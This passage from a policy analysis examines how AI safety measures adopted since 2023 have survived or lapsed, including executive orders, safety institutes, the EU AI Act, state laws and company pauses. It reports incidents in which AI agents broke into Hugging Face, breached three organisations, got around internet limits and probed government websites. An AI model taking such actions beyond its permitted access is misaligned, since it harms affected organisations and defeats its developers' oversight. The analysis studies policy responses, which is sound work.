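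The planner models are benchmarks, so it is reasonable for them to assume a planner who does not forget about danger, but their conclusions depend on how closely governments match that planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster development typically raises risk only with "sufficiently extreme policy failures" or if acceleration itself is dangerous. Legislatures often stop revising their rules, which is not usually considered an extreme failure. In the paper's simulation, that alone would be enough for the hazard to rise without limit, and faster growth would then increase the risk over any fixed number of years.

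Most of the likely errors make cumulative risk look too low, because most of these models let protection last until somebody decides otherwise.

| Model | Response variable | Implied form | Stated or unstated | Likely error if the form is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain of probabilities | Chance that people correct a serious AI failure | Correction lasts until 2070 | Unstated | Risk too low if corrections lapse |
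| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Share of consumption given up for safety | No memory; tightens as society gets richer | Stated | Risk too low, and faster growth looks too safe, if laws lag or freeze |
| Jones's 2024 model | Date on which the planner switches AI off | Complete and permanent protection after that date | Follows from the set-up | Risk too low if the shutdown ends |
| Growiec and Prettner | Safety spending, or never developing the technology | Permanent if the planner chooses never to develop | Follows from the set-up | Never developing looks too safe if restraint breaks down |
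| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies' incentives | Lasts as long as the conditions behind the incentives | Follows from the set-up | Risk too low if a rule ends during the race; either direction if the market outgrows it |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Cap on the scale of the technology | Cap can rise but not fall | Stated | Risk too low if a new government lifts the cap early |
| Bostrom | Launch date and safety progress | Ratchet in safety progress | Stated for safety progress, unstated for the wait | Launch risk too low if the wait ends early |
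| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One committee decision | Ratchet until superintelligence arrives | Unstated | Risk too low if the committee changes its mind |
| Cebrian and colleagues | Reports processed each month | Straight-line decay when supervisors neglect a risk | Stated | Risk too high if fixes last; too low if reports outgrow the budget |

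## How AI policy measures have lasted since 2023

In most published models, protection lasts until somebody decides to lower it. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have adopted and dropped enough protective measures to allow a first check of that assumption.

The record below covers prominent measures that a named government or company adopted between January 2023 and 4 December 2026, including those that take effect later. Each had to aim at least partly at the dangers of advanced AI. Requiring prominence biases the record, because a president who revokes an order makes headlines, while a minor reporting duty can survive for years without anyone writing about it. The record leaves out American limits on chip exports because they began in October 2022, and it does not cover China.

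| Measure | What prompted it | Legal form | Age in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, September 2023 | Its own forecasts of dangerous models | Company pledge | Ended after 29 months | Reversed |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Rapid progress after ChatGPT | Executive order | Ended after 15 months | Reversed |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Rapid progress after ChatGPT | Government office | 3 years | Intact, renamed |
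| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Rapid progress after ChatGPT | Government office | 3 years | Weakened, renamed twice |
| International summits, from November 2023 | Rapid progress after ChatGPT | Non-binding declarations | 3 years | Weakened |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | Plans dating from 2021 | Statute | 28 months | Weakened by delay |
| California's frontier AI law, January 2026 | No single incident | Statute | 11 months | Intact |
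| New York's RAISE Act | No single incident | Statute | Starts January 2027 | Intact |
| Illinois audit requirement | No single incident | Statute | Starts 2028 | Intact |
| Connecticut's whistleblower rules | No single incident | Statute | Recent | Intact |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | New models' hacking abilities | Executive order | 6 months | Intact |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Its agents' attack on another company | Company pause | Lasted two weeks | Ended |
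| Anthropic's pause, August 2026 | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Company pause | Lasted several weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | Agents that got around internet limits | Company pause | No end date announced | Unclear |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Reports of AI escaping its makers' control | Non-binding agreement | 2 months | Intact |
| Anthropic's delayed training run, November 2026 | Wish for stronger safeguards | Company pause | Days | Intact |

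### An order that came back in a weaker form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it through *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on his first day back in office, 448 days later.

Sixteen months after that, Trump signed an order on the most advanced models. Mingyan Liu describes how it works in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). National security agencies build a secret test of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks the developers to provide up to 30 days of access to those models before releasing them to "trusted partners". Developers take part voluntarily.

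Industry had already influenced the order's terms. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A count of reversals misses this kind of weakening, which happens before a measure is adopted.

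In a model, federal protection would step down to zero in January 2025 and step back up in June 2026. One or the other of the two orders was in force for 21 of the 37 months after October 2023. The size of the second step is hard to judge because the threshold is secret and the same official writes and applies the standard. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September. If agencies stopped applying it, outsiders might not notice for some time.

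### Two institutes with the same age and different fates

The British government set up the first public AI safety institute in November 2023, and the American government followed almost immediately. Both governments changed hands in the next 15 months, and each new government renamed its institute.

The British change was mild. In February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, gain a team on criminal misuse, and stop working on bias and freedom of speech. The minister, Peter Kyle, promised that its work "won't change". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security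 Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw a pivot away from safety. His concern matters for many harms, but in a model of catastrophic risk, ending the work on bias would reduce protection only slightly.

The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center stayed in the government's standards agency and kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers. The department narrowed the center's focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and asked it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie interpreted the change at the time as the same core mission under another name.

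Events in 2026 made that reading harder to defend. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April and that the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent head since. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre's name now includes the words "Super Intelligence", and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

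A study of agency closures would count both institutes as survivors. They had the same legal form and started within weeks of each other, but one kept its chair, money and output while the other lost most of its capacity to protect people. The second is a clear case of protection falling while an institution stays in place. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think that closeness to the president could bring the American centre more money and influence, so the fall may not be permanent.

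### Laws that are late, and laws that are new

The EU AI Act is the oldest statute in the record. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an opinion piece by an executive at the AI company SambaNova, attributes the delay to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. He does not think regulation is losing momentum.

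The 16- and 24-month delays to the high-risk rules reduce protection for people who apply for loans and jobs. They have little bearing on an irreversible loss of control over AI, which those rules were never mainly meant to prevent. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026, according to the National Law Review in July 2026. This report still counts the Act as weakened, because a duty protects nobody while it is repeatedly postponed.

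As of November 2026, several US states have passed frontier AI safety laws, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or give officials a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

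Trump signed an order in December 2025 on federal preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal ones, as Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* explains. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and the state laws were still in place a year later. Their survival is better evidence of durability than it would be if no one had tried to remove them, but the attempt may yet succeed in Congress or the courts.

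International AI summits have lost much of their original focus on safety. Britain hosted the first "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India later held their own. By the Paris summit in February 2025, "action" had replaced "safety" in the title. Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. The countries could change the subject of the declarations, which are not binding, without repealing anything.

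### What companies promised and what they did

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition weakens the commitment to pause when the race is closest, which is probably when a pause would do the most good.

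Incidents in summer 2026 led AI companies to pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. After Anthropic's models breached three organisations, the company stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

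In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Press reports disagree about the cause. The Press Trust of India tied the pause to an agent that had got around limits on internet access, and the Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed government websites. A pause that ends on a condition can last longer than one with a fixed end date, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the condition.

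Anthropic's latest pause did not follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller internal research continues and will offset some of the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company is also training sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Many of these changes could outlast the delay.

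Anthropic paused in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. A modeller who had assumed that protection ended with the pledge would have been wrong about that month. But the company can end the pause at any time, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law would secure wide compliance.

The White House accord, another voluntary measure, has grown so far. Six companies signed it in September, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December they will also publish a plan for monitoring their models, and by 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal controls in place, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which quotes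 the White House statement. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord, and companies can limit what an auditor sees or end the contract. The January deadline will give the first evidence of whether the signatories keep their commitments.

### Outcomes by legal form

| Legal form | Measures | Intact | Weakened | Reversed | Ended pause | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
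| Statute | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Executive order | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Government office | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-binding agreement | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company pledge or pause | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The counts are in the direction that the theory of repeal predicts. Nobody has reversed a statute, and both reversals were of measures that a president or company could end alone. The short pauses are in a separate column because they were meant to be temporary.

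However, the age of the measures explains the pattern almost as well. Six of the 16 measures began before December 2024, and only one of those, the British institute, is intact. Three are weaker and two are gone. Of the ten later measures, seven are intact, two were short pauses that ended, and one is unclear. Four of the five statutes are among the later measures. The fifth, the EU's, is the only one old enough to have been tested, and legislators delayed its main duties before they took effect.

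The result also depends on judgement. Most of the text of the EU AI Act still stands, so a stricter reader could call the Act intact, which would leave no weakened statutes. Someone who cared mainly about bias would call the British institute weakened.

The six older measures have so far lasted a combined total of about 15 years. Two were reversed, which implies a rate of 13 percent a year and a half-life of about five years. With so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the half-life runs from about 18 months to 44 years, assuming the reversals are independent and the rate is constant. That range includes the 19 years for American federal agencies and much of the two to eight years in the flood data, so the AI data are not yet enough to distinguish between them.

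California's law shows how slowly such evidence builds up. A law with a 19-year half-life has a 97 percent chance of surviving its first 11 months, and one with a five-year half-life has an 88 percent chance, so the law's survival so far barely helps distinguish between them. California's law would have to last nearly 11 years before its survival favoured the longer half-life by three to one. Four state laws don't provide four times the evidence, because one act of Congress could override them all.

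### Whether measures followed attention down

In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The figure rose to 52 percent in August 2023, when most of the first measures were being prepared, and stayed near that level, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

On the narrower question of losing control of AI, however, concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, according to a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Loss of control is closer to what most catastrophe models are about. Meanwhile, support for regulation stayed high. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. People seem to have kept favouring protection while thinking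 less about the worst danger, much as Americans did with pollution after the 1970s.

Attention rose again in 2026, at least to AI in general. In an NBC exit poll from the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter who named the issue may never have thought about an AI takeover. By early 2026, more than 800 American community groups were organising against data centres, mostly over water, electricity and noise. In an experiment with 3,467 British adults, published by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, human extinction was the AI harm least likely to move people to act.

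These polls asked different people different questions, so they don't form one curve with a measurable half-life, but they can be roughly compared with the dates of the measures. If the measures had weakened as attention fell, the setbacks should have clustered in 2024 and 2025, when concern was flat or falling, with few new measures.

The record only partly fits. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Paris summit moved away from safety a month later. But the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California's governor signed the state's AI law in September 2025. Two of the five setbacks, the dropped pledge and the EU delay, happened in 2026. The American centre also stopped publishing that year, while alarm about runaway AI agents was growing.

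The link between attention and policy measures was clearer when attention rose. The second executive order, the accord and the pauses all came in 2026. Legislators also became more active. According to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. Companies reacted within weeks, but Congress still had not passed a law after several years of proposals.

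### Why governments and companies pulled back

A measure shows decay in Downs's sense only if it lapses because people have stopped paying attention. The five setbacks have several other possible causes, and more than one may have contributed to the same setback.

The change of government best explains why the Biden order was revoked. Experts expected the revocation before Trump took office, according to GovTech, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) describes it as a kept promise. Its timing followed from the election. A new government does not always have this effect, since ministers from the opposing party kept the British institute and its chair. The change probably mattered in Washington because the candidates disagreed about AI rules.

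A model needs a different curve for reversals of this kind, one in which protection stays flat between elections and can drop on inauguration day. The presidency has changed party at each of the last three elections. If that continued, and each new president revoked half of the contested orders, those orders would have a half-life of four years, even if attention rose the whole time.

Low public attention may still have made the reversal politically easy. A candidate can promise to revoke an order if few voters will punish him for it, and few people based their vote on AI in 2024. Two years later, when AI was a major issue in the midterm campaigns, the same president signed a new order and an accord. His general view had not changed, since the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly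 burdensome regulation". This case covers only one politician and one rise in attention. It fits the idea that public attention limits what a government dares to do, but models' hacking abilities also grew over those years and might have led to the order without any public pressure.

Industry has pushed both to weaken and to strengthen government oversight of AI. Its pressure probably helped cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30. Yet Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, citing Politico, that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation came to call his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American testing centre more money. Large developers may prefer one predictable national rule to decisions that change from month to month. Lobbying is therefore a poor predictor of whether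 a measure will last.

American officials often cite competition with China. The White House argued that the Biden order threatened "American technological leadership", and Trump has said that the country cannot let China take the lead. The administration's decisions about chips make this harder to accept as the main reason, because a government mainly worried about losing the race would have been less likely to approve chip sales to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped by then. In November, though, it closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. Competition better explains why Anthropic dropped its pledge,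 but not all of its rivals were Chinese.

Officials' new judgements about cost are the explanation that best fits the EU delay. They found that companies could not comply with standards that did not yet exist. This explanation is easy to confuse with Downs's view that people lose interest once they learn what a solution costs. But in Brussels it was officials and companies who learned about the costs, and officials postponed the rules without any sign that the public had stopped caring. Industry pressure may also have contributed, since companies gain from delay.

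| Setback | Best-supported explanation | Another plausible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked Executive Order 14110 | Change of government | Low attention made it cheap |
| Weakened US institute | Change of government | Neglect, or White House control over findings |
| Summits that moved away from safety | Unclear | Fading attention, or a wish for growth |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | Competition between companies | Competition with China |
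| Delayed EU rules | New judgements about cost | Industry pressure |

Fading attention may have contributed to the first three of the five cases, but other explanations have better support in all five. It most likely played a part in the summits, because governments changed their subject without an election or a new finding that would explain the change. A modeller who gave every AI measure the half-life of flood insurance might get the average rate of loss about right for the wrong reason, and would misjudge when losses happen.

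Democrats won the midterm elections and take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, so that it would override only weaker state laws and add audits for companies that use AI to build new AI. To become law, the bill would need either the signature of President Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. It would be the first federal law on frontier AI, and no president could end it alone the way Trump ended Biden's executive order.
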